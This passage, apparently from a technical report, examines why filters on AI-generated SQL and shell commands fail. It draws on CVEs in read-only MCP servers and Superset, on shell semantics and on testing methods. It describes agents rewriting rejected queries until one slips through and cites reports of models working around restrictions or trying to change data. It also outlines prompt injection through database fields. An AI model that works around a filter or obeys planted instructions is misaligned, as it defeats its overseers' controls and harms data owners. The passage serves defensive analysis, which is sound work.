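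AWS Labs' MCP server for PostgreSQL had a simpler filter, and its main faults were omissions from a denylist. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes the result as a way to modify data through a connection that should have been read-only. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, which compares the code before and after the fix, shows that the old list included the keyword for changing a session setting but not the function that does the same thing. The pattern matched only whole words, so it missed the keyword inside the function's name. A query that looked like a read could therefore change settings that other protections depended on. The new version blocks that function in read-only mode, along with a family of functions that connect to other databases.

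The same release, 1.1.7, also blocks a form of the COPY statement that can start a program on the database's host. AWS lists this as a separate flaw in *CVE-2026-87911* (2026). It affected only PostgreSQL servers that customers run themselves, and only if the database account was a superuser or had permission to start programs. The omission was serious for a filter described as read-only, because the statement can affect the whole machine and not just the data.

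Besides adding functions to the list, version 1.1.7 repaired how the filter read queries. According to HOL, the old patterns could miss a listed function if its name was in double quotes, although PostgreSQL treats the quoted and unquoted forms of such a name as the same. A clean-up step also removed some comment marks before the filter could look for them. Both faults are failures of the same-reading condition. Either the incomplete list or the misreading of queries would have been enough to make the filter unsound.

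### Apache Superset's repeated repairs

Apache Superset is an open-source program for exploring data and making charts. Its SQL Lab feature lets analysts with accounts write their own queries, and administrators can make a database connection read-only. The filter then has to decide from a query's text whether it might write to the database, just as it would if a model had written the query.

Superset also restricts which PostgreSQL functions a query may call. After fixing an earlier flaw in these restrictions, CVE-2024-39887, the developers had to block three more functions. They did so in version 4.1.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-92qf-8gh3-gwcm*.

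That version also fixed the read-only check. According to GCVE (2024), another vulnerability database, Superset could misclassify a specially written data-changing statement as a read-only query and run it. The flaw, CVE-2024-55633, affected only PostgreSQL connections whose database user had more than read-only permissions.

Fourteen months later, Apache announced another bypass of the read-only check on PostgreSQL. Gaspar (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-23984* that Superset blocked ordinary INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE statements but failed to detect them inside certain specially crafted statements. Users who had upgraded to 4.1.0 because of the first bypass were still exposed to the second, which version 6.0.0 fixed.

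The notices don't describe what the developers changed in Superset's SQL parsing or show which condition failed. Superset may have built a different tree from PostgreSQL's, in which case the same-reading condition failed and a better parser would fix it. Or it may have built the right tree but checked only the outer statement, in which case the rule was inadequate and needed to search the whole tree.

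The repetition illustrates how hard it is to repair a filter one report at a time. The first repair was not necessarily careless, since the two crafted statements may have had little in common. But testing a repair with the reported statement reveals little about whether the filter also rejects other statements with the same effect. For Superset, the only published evidence that it does is the absence of a further report, and the same was true of the releases from 4.1.0 onwards until February 2026.

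### How common these failures are

Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester, has done the broadest survey of these filters. He examined 19 SQL servers described as read-only and found vulnerabilities in 18, spending less than half an hour on each of the 18 (Hildebrand, 2026, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, summary of a talk from September).

An earlier instalment, from July, covered 14 vulnerable servers. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, an article by the founder of a company that sells database dashboards, divides those failures into three types:

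- The denylist omitted a harmful operation. This is a failure of the adequate-rule condition.
- The filter accepted several statements at once, or a data-changing statement attached to a WITH clause. The former is usually a reading failure, and the latter can be a failure of the rule even when the tree is correct.
- The server joined a tool's arguments directly to SQL text, as the Doris server did. This breaks the same-text condition.

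Neither Hildebrand's summary nor Vivek's article gives the number of failures of each type, so the survey can't show which condition fails most often. All three types appear among the individual advisories above, which is some evidence that those cases aren't isolated. Vivek reports that the affected servers included the official one for the MariaDB database, and that on PostgreSQL a combination of flaws could let an attacker run code on the host.

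Hildebrand chose the 19 servers, 18 of which failed. Akamai's researchers reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and reported vulnerabilities in three projects. The two results are hard to compare because Akamai looked at how servers communicate with all kinds of back-end systems, and its findings included missing authentication, which is unrelated to parsing. Hildebrand looked only at servers described as read-only and tried to get around that restriction by hand. Neither sample was random, so neither result can be used to estimate how many filters in use are unsound.

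The published record is selective in other ways. A flaw appears in it only if somebody looks for it, finds it and reports it. Researchers have more reason to examine popular products, and simple faults are easier to find than subtle ones, so disagreements over comments and multiple statements may be overrepresented compared with differences in how two parsers group conditions. A filter with no CVE entries may be sound, or nobody may have examined it. Organizations that publish notices about flaws in their own products, as AWS and Apache do, can also look worse than those that don't.

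Severity scores are an unreliable guide to danger. OSV's entry for the three missing Superset functions lists scores of 9.8 out of 10 (critical) and 2.3 (low). The scores come from two versions of the same scoring system. The higher score is based on the assumption that an attacker needs no account and can do extensive damage, and the lower one on the assumption that an attacker has an account and can see a limited amount of data.

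These advisories contain almost no evidence that anyone was harmed. In MITRE's entry for the ProxySQL flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration exists. The entry for the first Superset bypass lists "none". HOL does not claim that anyone exploited the AWS flaw. These entries date from soon after publication and record what was publicly known then. Attacks may also go unnoticed, especially with a flaw like ProxySQL's, where the tool reported a successful read while the database carried out a write.

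## Shell commands and general-purpose code, whose meaning is settled at run time

A database parses a whole SQL statement before it runs any of it. A shell reads a command, replaces parts of it with values from the computer's current state, runs the result, and then parses the next command. A filter that has only the text therefore lacks some of the information the shell will use. A shell also mostly starts other programs, whereas PostgreSQL uses its own code for operations such as deleting rows. A grammar of the shell language doesn't describe what those other programs do.

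Coding agents depend on shells, and the sample tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) passes each command to the system's standard shell. By default it blocks certain destructive commands, and it runs any command on a read-only list, such as listing a folder or printing a file, without asking the user. The tool's description gives its side effects as "anything the command does".

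### From a typed line to a running program

Most Unix shells follow the POSIX standard, at least roughly. According to the 2024 edition from The Open Group (2024), a shell handles a simple command in this order:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words and operators.
2. It parses the tokens into commands.
3. It expands each word, replacing variables with their values, sums with their results, and any command inside the word with that command's output.
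4. It splits the results of these replacements into separate words, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks.
5. It replaces file-name patterns with the names of matching files.
6. It removes the quotation marks.
7. It connects the command's input and output to any files the line specifies.
8. It finds the program and runs it.

Suppose a variable called report holds a file name with a space in it. The program cat prints the files it is given:

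```sh
report="theft totals.txt"
cat $report
cat "$report"
```

On the second line, the words change like this:

```
tokens:            cat | $report
after expansion:   cat | theft totals.txt
after splitting:   cat | theft | totals.txt
```

So cat looks for two files, theft and totals.txt. The double quotes on the third line prevent the splitting, so cat gets the single name the user meant. Greenberg and Blatt (2019) give a similar example in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* and warn that expansion can very easily produce too many or too few arguments.

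A filter could split `cat $report` into tokens exactly as the shell does and still be unable to determine which files `cat` will open. Here the variable is set one line earlier, but its value could have come from an earlier command or from the environment the shell started with. The filter may also be unable to determine which program will run, because the shell expands the first word too and takes the first piece of the result as the command name.

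A shell command can use one program's output as an argument to another. The filter would have to run the first program to get that output, but it is supposed to decide whether that program should run. The files that a file-name pattern matches depend on which files exist when the shell expands it, and another program can create a matching file after the check.

The same-reading condition is therefore much harder to meet for shell commands than for SQL. A command's effects depend on its list of words after expansion, and expansion depends on the session state, which includes every variable, the files in the folder and the output of other programs.

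### Aliases, the environment and the installed shell

Even the way a shell splits a script into tokens can depend on what has already run. An alias is a user's shorthand for command text. Bash, the most common shell on Linux, replaces aliases while it is still splitting the input, according to GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, so an alias can change how Bash parses the words after it. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) includes a short script that defines an alias one way if a certain program succeeds and another way if it fails. Depending on the result, a later line either starts a loop or passes the same words to a command as arguments. A parser would have to predict whether an arbitrary program succeeds, so tokenizing shell text correctly is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if scripts may define aliases only outside conditionals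 and loops.

The environment also affects which program a name refers to. For a plain name, the shell first checks its own special commands and any functions the user has defined. For most other names, it then searches the folders listed in the PATH variable and runs the first match. This resembles PostgreSQL's search_path, except that the wrong match is an arbitrary program instead of a table. A filter that approves programs by their plain names also has to control PATH and the defined functions.

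Shells also differ from one another. The sample tool runs whatever is installed as /bin/sh, which on Debian and Ubuntu is a small shell called dash. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" in the standard and 17 of "undefined", each of which lets shells behave differently. They also ran 418 tests from the official POSIX suite on the shells in Debian 9, released in 2017. Bash failed 4 tests in its strict mode and 8 outside it, dash failed 20, and mksh failed 35.

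Shells also add their own features. According to GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, brace expansion, which turns a list in braces into several words, happens before all other expansions. POSIX permits brace expansion but doesn't require it, and a shell without it passes the braces on as ordinary text. A filter for shell commands therefore needs to use the dialect of the shell that will run them, just as a SQL filter needs to use the dialect of its database.

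### What a tool can learn before the command runs

Most real scripts are easier to parse than the worst cases suggest. colis-anr's *Morbig* parses POSIX shell scripts into syntax trees without running them. Jeannerod and colleagues found that it successfully parsed 99.88% of 31,521 Debian installation scripts, taking 12 milliseconds per script on average. Only two scripts defined aliases, and thirty used eval, a command that assembles text while the script runs and then executes it as shell code.

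Jeannerod and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate doesn't show that the trees are right. Even a correct tree contains the words as written, before the shell expands them. In well over half of the scripts' "for" loops, the parser could determine from the text which items the loop would go through. In the rest, the list could depend on a variable, a command's output or a file-name pattern.

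Greenberg and Blatt's Smoosh models what happens after parsing. It is a formal definition of the shell's behaviour that also works as a shell, and it passed all 418 POSIX tests. Proving a shell filter sound requires a definition like this. Smoosh can also simulate a script and show each step of expansion, but in simulation it can't run external programs and doesn't track what files contain. Greenberg and Blatt explain that a faithful model of the shell can end up including any amount of the operating system.

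To predict a script's effects, a tool also needs a description of every program the script calls, which parsing the script doesn't supply. *Caruca* (2025) notes that Shseer, an analyser that looks for accidental damage to files, depends on a complete specification of what must be true before each command runs and what will have changed afterwards.

The most capable analyser of this kind is probably SaSh. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, reports tests of SaSh on scripts with known bugs, including the 2015 Linux updater for Steam, a game service. The updater worked out which folder it was in, stored the result in a variable, and later deleted everything in that folder. If a user started the same, unmodified script from inside the folder, the variable was empty, and the script deleted every file the user had permission to delete.

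SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. ShellCheck, the standard tool for checking shell scripts, reported 42. But SaSh gets these results by optimistically assuming that commands succeed unless the script itself tests for failure, and by looking for bugs that appear even in a well-behaved environment. Its developers argue that almost any script is dangerous in some environment, so a tool that warned about every possibility would flag nearly every script.

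This is a sensible choice for finding programmers' mistakes, but it would make a filter unsound, because a sound filter's verdict has to hold in every state in scope. Other analysers don't guarantee this either. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), ABash, an analyser for Bash scripts, guarantees neither soundness nor completeness because Bash is so dynamic.

### Python looks up names while it runs

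General-purpose languages pose a similar problem, even when parsing is easy. Take this line of Python:

```python
n = records.count("theft")
```

Python includes a module that exposes its own parser, so a filter can build the same syntax tree as the engine if both use the same version. For the expression `records.count(item)`, the tree shows that the program will look up `count` on `records` and call it. If `records` is a list, the call counts matching items, but `records` could also be an object whose `count` method saves a log to disk. Python determines which method to call when it runs the line, and earlier code may have replaced either `records` or its `count` method.

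A Python program can also compute the names of the functions it calls and the modules it loads at run time, or execute a string as code. A filter can't list the functions such a program will call by reading the names in its source code.

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers for many languages. Of the 99 papers that discussed their tools' limitations, 21 listed dynamic features such as code generated at run time. The true number is probably higher, since the survey could count only the limitations that researchers chose to mention. Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by banning such features or by translating the model's Python into a more limited language before running it.

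### Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

Better analysis can't remove this difficulty entirely. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can determine correctly for every program whether it has that property. "Never deletes a file" is one such property.

The argument is short when applied to a filter. Suppose a filter always reaches a verdict and is both sound and complete for the policy "delete nothing". Take any program Q that only does arithmetic, and give the filter this program:

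```
run Q
delete notes.txt
```

The program deletes the file if and only if Q finishes, so the filter accepts the program exactly when Q runs forever. Such a filter can't exist, because we could use it to determine whether any given calculation ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The proof assumes that programs can run without a time limit. The sample tool stops a command after 120 seconds by default, and whether a program deletes a file in that time is decidable in principle by simulating it for that long. But the simulation would need exact copies of the files, the other programs and every reply from the network, so the time limit helps very little in practice.

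The theorem rules out only the combination of soundness and completeness, so a filter can still be sound if it rejects whatever it can't resolve. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) describes the traditional method, over-approximation, which treats any program behavior the analysis can't exclude as possible. As a result, it rejects some harmless programs.

For a shell, a filter of this kind could accept a command only if it meets three requirements:

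- every word is plain text, with nothing to expand;
- the program's name leads to one known file, whatever the aliases, functions and PATH;
- the filter has a rule for each option and argument, based on what the program does with it.

How disruptive it is to ban a shell feature depends on how often scripts use it. Banning eval would have affected only 30 of the 31,521 Debian scripts, but banning variables would have affected far more, since 1,147 of the 3,564 "for" loops alone took their items from expressions containing variables. These were installation scripts, though, and an agent that issues one command at a time can often write out the actual file name when the filter rejects a variable.

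### Flaws in coding agents' command approval

Published flaws show that many agents fall well short of this. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that a mid-2026 survey by the firm Adversa AI found that ten of eleven agents did not adequately guard the boundary between command and shell.

KIberblick's German article *Coding-Agenten* (2026) covers five advisories from October 2026. Two of them concern agents that check shell commands against a list of permitted ones. Mistral Vibe's parser missed code that the shell evaluated only at run time, a flaw fixed in version 2.25.4. Roo Code altered a command's text before checking it but then ran the original. This flaw won't be fixed because the developers discontinued the project in May.

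Of the four conditions, Mistral Vibe's flaw violated "same reading" and Roo Code's violated "same text". Mistral Vibe used a proper Bash parser, which goes beyond searching for forbidden words.

### How much a better parser would help

A parser that matched the shell exactly would prevent many of these failures. A filter with the shell's grammar wouldn't confuse quoted text with code or overlook a second command on the same line. If it also checked the original, unmodified text, it would avoid Roo Code's mistake. SC Media reports that agents whose filters split commands into tokens were better protected than those that only searched for strings, though some types of bypass in the survey still worked against them.

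Even a perfect parser would produce a tree of unexpanded words, so a filter has to check their values later, as the command runs. *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* (Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues) deals with the same problem in speeding up scripts by running parts of them in parallel. Expansion often depends on the current state of the shell and its files, so the system alternates between running a script and analysing it. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that halts a script before a dangerous action if analysis beforehand couldn't establish that the script was safe. A filter that worked this way could check the final program name and arguments.

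*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a filter for agents' shell commands, gives some idea of what careful parsing achieves without this. It simplifies and parses each command, then scores the program, the file paths and any known dangerous patterns. It passes doubtful cases to a language model. On a balanced test set, it wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 85.64%, implying that it caught only about three-quarters of the dangerous commands. Without the language model, it scored almost as well, at 84.99%, and took about a third of a millisecond per command.

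Those results are useful for a filter that barely interrupts ordinary work, but CARE isn't sound, and its developers don't claim it is. They aim for limited simplification, not a full account of what a command means, and they say CARE doesn't replace a sandbox, which limits what a running program can do. A sound filter would have to reject every command it couldn't parse, but CARE rejects such a command outright only if the text also contains signs of high risk.

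Even a filter that determined a command's final words exactly would still have to account for what the program does with them. Some of the bypasses in Adversa AI's survey relied on destructive options of seemingly innocuous utilities. A filter that allowlists such a utility by name would accept these commands even after parsing them correctly, because the fault is in the rule. Rules for individual options can close such gaps, but developers have to write them for every permitted program and check them again when a new version adds an option.

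Some programs are too general for such rules. The sample tool's description recommends using the tool to run tests and build software. A command that runs a project's tests may be two plain words with nothing to expand, but it executes whatever code is in the test files, which the agent may have just written. To judge the command, the filter would have to analyse the tests, which are programs in a general-purpose language, so Rice's theorem applies to them as well. If the filter rejects every test run it can't resolve, the agent loses one of its main ways of checking its own work.

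## Adversarial and merely inventive generators

The filters in the published advisories were unsound, and the harm an unsound filter lets through depends on the texts it receives. It is therefore important to know why a model would write something the filter misreads.

### Hostile text, obstacles and accidents

An attacker can steer the model through text it reads. Suppose an agent summarises crime reports, and the attacker has hidden instructions in the description of one incident. The model may follow them and write the query the attacker wants. If the filter is open source, the attacker can test queries against a private copy for weeks before planting one that works.

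A model can also find a gap in the filter while doing an ordinary task, without anyone intending harm. When the filter rejects a query, an agent may treat the rejection like any other error and keep rewriting the query until a version passes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which the company's model Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

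Finally, a model can mix up dialects by accident. It was trained on examples in many dialects, so it may use a MySQL operator in a query for PostgreSQL. A filter with a lenient parser may then interpret the query by MySQL's rules, while PostgreSQL applies its own.

A sound filter rejects every harmful query, whatever produced it, whereas a measured error rate applies only to the source of the test queries. If developers give a model 10,000 ordinary questions and the filter never accepts a harmful query, they have some evidence that harmful queries rarely get through by accident. They have much less evidence about what the model will write after the filter has rejected its last five queries, and almost none about an attacker, who needs to find only one harmful query that the filter accepts.

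### The argument that a harmless generator needs only a good filter

Many agents work for a company's own analysts and face no obvious attacker. For them, there is a reasonable argument that soundness is unnecessary:

1. The generator does not aim to cause harm or to get around the filter.
2. It therefore writes a harmful query that the filter accepts only by accident.
3. Such accidents are rare, and developers can measure their rate by testing.
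4. The rate in use will match the rate in the tests.
5. At that rate, the damage costs less than the legitimate queries that a sound filter would reject.

If all five premises hold, a statistically good filter is the better choice. They may well hold for an assistant that queries a nightly copy of public crime records, where a deleted table would be back the next morning.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model with harmless aims will get past the filter only by accident. A well-meaning model can still carry out somebody else's instructions, so the argument also requires everything the model reads to be harmless, including any database field that customers or members of the public can fill in. The inference also fails if the model rewrites rejected queries until the filter accepts one, because its accepted queries are then not a random sample of its mistakes.

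Comparing the downsides requires considering the worst likely effect of a failure as well as the failure rate. One failure in a million queries matters little if it slows the server for a minute, but a great deal if it exposes every customer's records. Measurements can help determine whether accidents are rare and whether their rate stays the same.

### How often models get the dialect wrong

*UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,534 questions in each of 16 SQL dialects. Each prompt named the dialect and described the tables, and the model had one attempt per question. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 54.63% of questions correctly on average.

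Gao and colleagues then sorted that model's failures by cause. One category covers syntax and functions that the database doesn't support, along with mistakes in quoting and type conversion. Multiplying the category's share by the number of failures gives these figures for seven of the databases:

| Database | Wrong answers | Syntax and function errors | Share of all 1,534 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
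| SQLite | 616 | 4 | 0.3% |
| PostgreSQL | 691 | 14 | 0.9% |
| MySQL | 636 | 31 | 2.0% |
| Oracle | 556 | 55 | 3.6% |
| SQL Server | 671 | 57 | 3.7% |
| Druid | 922 | 520 | 33.9% |
| Teradata | 955 | 548 | 35.7% |

With the same model and questions, the rate on Teradata was about 40 times the rate on PostgreSQL. Gao and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less Teradata and Druid code, and that these systems have more functions unique to them.

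The pattern extends beyond SQL. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, including Cypher, which queries graph databases. Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the models wrote correct programs, and differences between models for only 8%. The test left out the leading closed models, and including them might have widened the gap between models. Still, developers should measure the error rate separately for each language they use.

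These rates don't measure filter failure, because a query that the database rejects for using the wrong dialect does no harm. The errors that matter to a filter are in queries that run with a different meaning. *PolySQL* (Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues, 2026) looked for queries that models got right on SQLite but wrong on one of five other databases. Across 16 models, accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on the other databases than on SQLite. Faulty logic, such as a wrong condition, caused 61% of these errors, and dialect syntax caused only 8%.

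Perlitz and colleagues used a language model to sort the dialect errors and told it to class many type mismatches as faulty logic, even if the database had refused to run the query. The 61% therefore includes some queries that did no harm, so the classification doesn't quite support the conclusion that most dialect errors run without any warning.

Whether a query causes an error also depends on how strict the database is. In *Post-SQLFix* (2026), the same model-written queries produced 68 errors on MySQL and 117 on PostgreSQL. MySQL often converts between data types automatically and returns an empty value when a query divides by zero, whereas PostgreSQL stops with an error.

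None of these benchmarks measures how often a filter and a database interpret the same query differently. The risk from accidental mismatches also depends on the policy the filter enforces. A dialect error seldom turns a question about thefts into a command to delete the theft records. It could more easily defeat a rule that limits each query to one customer's rows, because that rule depends on how the query's conditions are grouped. Newer models probably make fewer dialect errors than the models in these tests.

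### Twenty rewrites

The argument for a statistically good filter also assumes that the rate stays the same after a rejection. Suppose that an agent keeps rewriting a rejected query, and that each rewrite has a 0.5% chance of being harmful yet accepted. If the rewrites are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in 20 rewrites is:

```
1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%
```

A filter that fails on one text in 200 would therefore fail on nearly one such task in ten.

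This calculation assumes the agent makes all 20 rewrites. If half of all rewrites were harmless and accepted, and the agent stopped at the first accepted one, the chance of harm would be only about 1%, because most runs would end after a rewrite or two. Long runs happen when no permitted query can complete the task, for example because the answer is in a forbidden table. An agent that doesn't give up will therefore make the most attempts on the tasks the policy is meant to stop.

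Successive rewrites are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. It would be lower if the risk were concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose one task in 20 has a 10% chance of failure per rewrite and the other tasks have none. The average is still 0.5% per rewrite, but a randomly chosen task has only a 4.4% chance of a failure over 20 rewrites. A model that keeps submitting nearly the same query also makes fewer independent attempts than the formula counts.

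The figure would be higher if the model learned from each rejection. If the chance started at 0.5% and rose by half a percentage point with every rewrite, it would reach 10% on the twentieth, and the combined chance over all twenty would be 66%. These numbers are illustrative, but learning seems the more likely effect for a capable agent that can see all its earlier attempts.

Limiting retries is a simple precaution. The Chicago crime agent described earlier allowed at most two further attempts, which would bring the 9.5% down to about 1%. The limit has to cover the whole task, or the agent can reset it by starting a new query. The system could also stop and ask a person after several rejections, since they suggest that the task itself may conflict with the policy.

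### What a rejection message gives away

If a filter's rejection message names the function that triggered it, the model may remove that function, as the developer hopes, or try to get the same effect another way. A detailed message should reduce the number of rewrites in legitimate tasks, but it can also raise the chance that each rewrite gets a harmful query past an unsound filter.

Detailed messages are useful when they come from the database and describe errors in the query. In *Dial*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up each dialect's rules and repairs failed queries using the database's error messages. They tested it on 2,218 questions, keeping only those whose reference query would fail on at least one of six databases. With an earlier prompting method, 50% of GPT-5.2's queries ran on PostgreSQL, 47% on SQL Server and 63% on Oracle. With Dial, the figures were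 between 97% and 99.8%. In a separate test on 300 cases, turning off only the repair loop reduced the share of queries that ran from 99.67% to 89.67%.

However, a repaired query may run and still be wrong. On PostgreSQL, the share of GPT-5.2's queries that ran but did not return the expected answer rose from 20% with the earlier method to 48% with Dial. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because Zhang and colleagues found ambiguous questions and overly strict marking in their benchmark. But syntax errors stop some bad queries by chance, and repairing those errors lets the queries run.

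Zhang and colleagues also found that unconstrained repair by a model often changes what a query computes. Dial therefore compares each repaired query with a plan of the intended operations and rejects it if, for example, a required condition is missing. That condition could be the one that limits the query to a single customer, so a filter has to check every rewrite from scratch, however small the change looks.

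Developers can pass on the database's errors in full but have the filter report only which policy the query broke, for example that the connection is read-only. The model can then explain to the user that the task isn't permitted, but the message doesn't reveal which pattern or node triggered the rejection. This gives little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the filter. If the filter is sound, detailed messages don't make it easier to bypass.

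### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose developers test the filter on 3,000 queries, drawn independently from the same mix it will receive in use, and it never accepts a harmful one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n.

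At 50,000 queries a day, a rate of 0.1% allows 50 failures a day. The real number may be much smaller, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to establish that. The developers would need about 150,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day, and about 55 million to lower it to one a year.

The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of queries that the filter will receive in use, and both conditions are easy to break. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions may be worth little more than 30 independent tests. The mix of queries can change if, for example, the developers switch models. In the transcripts discussed earlier, Sonnet 5 tried to change data and GPT-5.6 did not, so a clean record with GPT-5.6 would be weak evidence of how the filter performs with Sonnet 5. A test set made up of first attempts also doesn't cover the queries that a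 model rewrites after a rejection.

The tests must also be able to detect a failure. A test that checked only the replies from ProxySQL's tool would have missed the renamed table and recorded a pass. Testers need to compare the database before and after each query and, for policies about reading, also need a record of which tables the query used.

A filter's failure rate hardly matters against an attacker, because the attacker doesn't choose texts at random. Some of the read-only servers that Hildebrand quickly broke might have passed thousands of tests with ordinary questions.

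### Differential testing

Most random tests use queries that both parsers read the same way. Differential testing looks for the exceptions by giving several parsers the same input and flagging any difference in the results, as in Sassaman and colleagues' comparison of parse trees. Nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand, so a computer can generate and run huge numbers of inputs, which is known as fuzzing. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies differential testing to programs that read Python's pickle format for saved objects.

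Ali's thesis uses fuzzing to search for differentials automatically. A separate framework in the thesis tests whether a parser is correct, using inputs generated from a grammar. According to Ali and Smith, differentials are hard to detect partly because parsers are often mixed in with the rest of a program's code, which makes them difficult to study alone.

Researchers have found many discrepancies this way. PickleFuzzer cites a study in which Kim and colleagues tested four assemblers, programs that turn written instructions into machine code, and found 497 discrepancies across six processor architectures. *Differential Testing of YAML Parsers*, a master's thesis on a common format for configuration files, compared 16 parsers on 1,000 generated tests. The parsers assigned different meanings to 28.9% to 41.1% of the tests that the method could compare. Because the tests were generated, these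 percentages don't show how often the parsers differ on ordinary files.

The YAML thesis used a majority vote among parsers to decide which reading was standard. A SQL filter does not need a vote, because the engine's reading determines what happens, even if every other parser parses the query differently.

*dippy_gram* (Kallus and Smith, 2023) reports that earlier fuzzers of this type that used code coverage to guide their search compared only exit codes, the numbers that programs return to report success or failure. Kallus and Smith also compared the programs' output, and found numerous bugs in Python libraries for parsing web addresses. A test for SQL filters has to compare output too, because two parsers can both accept a query and build different trees.

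For a SQL filter, the procedure could work like this:

1. Collect queries that the model has written, including rewrites after rejections, and generate variations using the engine's grammar.
2. Run each query through the filter and through the engine's own parser, under every combination of settings in scope.
3. Reduce both trees to what the filter's rule examines, such as the statement types, tables, functions and grouping of conditions.
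4. Set aside the queries that the filter rejects, and report any differences among the rest.

The third step removes many trivial differences between the trees. An and colleagues made this kind of comparison, checking SQLGlot's table names against those from PostgreSQL's official parser.

This procedure tests only the same-reading condition, so it would probably not have found the flaw in Postgres MCP Pro, which was in the rule. To find flaws of that kind, testers have to run the accepted queries on a disposable database and observe the effects, as *ParseGap* does for shell commands.

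A long fuzzing run that finds no disagreements doesn't give a failure rate for real use, where the mix of queries is different. Fuzzing is mainly useful for the disagreements it finds. Developers can fix each one and keep the query as a test to rerun whenever the filter, the database or its settings change.

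## Giving the filter and the engine a single reading

Fuzzing finds disagreements between the filter and the engine one at a time. A better design would make them impossible, or at least harmless. Developers can have the engine parse the code for the filter, run a query regenerated from the syntax tree the filter approved, restrict the model to a small language, or reject whatever the filter can't interpret.

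### Asking the engine

SQLite is a database engine that runs as a library inside other programs. It lets an application approve or refuse each action in a statement during compilation, as SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* describes:

1. The application registers a function, called an authorizer, on a database connection.
2. It passes a statement to SQLite to compile.
3. During compilation, SQLite calls the authorizer for each action, with a code for the type of action and the names involved.
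4. The authorizer returns OK, IGNORE or DENY. A single DENY makes the whole statement fail.
5. If compilation succeeds, the application runs the compiled statement.

Suppose the model should only count crimes. The authorizer could return OK for SELECT, for READ on the table crime_incidents and for FUNCTION with the name count, and DENY for everything else. The query that counts thefts in 2020 then produces calls like these, all of which get OK:

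```
SELECT
FUNCTION   count
READ       crime_incidents, CRIME_TYPE
READ       crime_incidents, YEAR
```

Now suppose the model tries to clear out old records:

```sql
DELETE FROM crime_incidents WHERE "YEAR" = 2001;
```

SQLite calls the authorizer with the action DELETE and the table name crime_incidents, and the authorizer returns DENY. Compilation then fails with an error, so the statement never runs and the table is unchanged.

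The authorizer can also detect when a query reads a table through a view, which a filter on query text can't do. According to SQLite, one of the arguments in the call is then the view's name. The same argument identifies triggers, which are stored statements that run when rows change.

With only one parser, the filter and the engine read the text the same way, whatever the dialect or settings. They also work from the same text, provided the application runs the compiled statement and doesn't send the text again by another route.

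The developer still has to write an adequate rule. The manual's example authorizer allows only SELECT statements. The documentation of xqlite, an SQLite library for Elixir, instead suggests a denylist for a read-only console, with entries such as insert, update and drop_table. A denylist of action codes is easier to get right than a denylist of SQL words, because SQLite publishes all 33 codes. But the developer can still omit one, and a later version of SQLite could add more.

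IGNORE is easy to misuse. For a READ, it replaces the column's values with NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. If CRIME_TYPE were hidden this way, the theft query would return 0 without an error, and the model might report that Chicago had no thefts. For a DELETE, SQLite still deletes the rows, but one by one instead of using a faster method.

The manual has other cautions:

- The authorizer is off by default, and each connection has at most one, so registering a second replaces the first.
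- The authorizer must stay in place while the statement runs, because SQLite may recompile it if the database's structure has changed.
- Apart from such recompiling, SQLite doesn't check authorisation during execution. A stricter policy therefore doesn't affect statements that the application has already compiled.

The authorizer checks only statements on the connection where it is set, and a SELECT it approves can still run for a very long time. SQLite's *Defense Against Dark Arts* therefore recommends other precautions alongside it, including a time limit, a memory limit and a much lower maximum statement length.

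### Copying the engine's parser

A filter outside the database server can't use a hook like SQLite's, but it may be able to use a copy of the server's parser. pganalyze's libpg_query is a C library built from PostgreSQL's own source code, and the Python package pglast is based on it. The filter passes the query to the library, applies its rule to the resulting tree, and sends the original text to the server. The filter and the server read queries the same way only as long as the copied parser matches the server's.

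The filter's parser and the engine can stop matching when PostgreSQL releases a new version. libpg_query's *Changelog* dates the PostgreSQL 17 parser to September 2024, a day after PostgreSQL 17 came out. The PostgreSQL 18 parser followed in May 2026, about eight months after the server's release. An outdated parser usually rejects syntax it lacks, which is safe. But a new version can also change the meaning of existing SQL, as PostgreSQL 19 did for connections that had used the old backslash rule.

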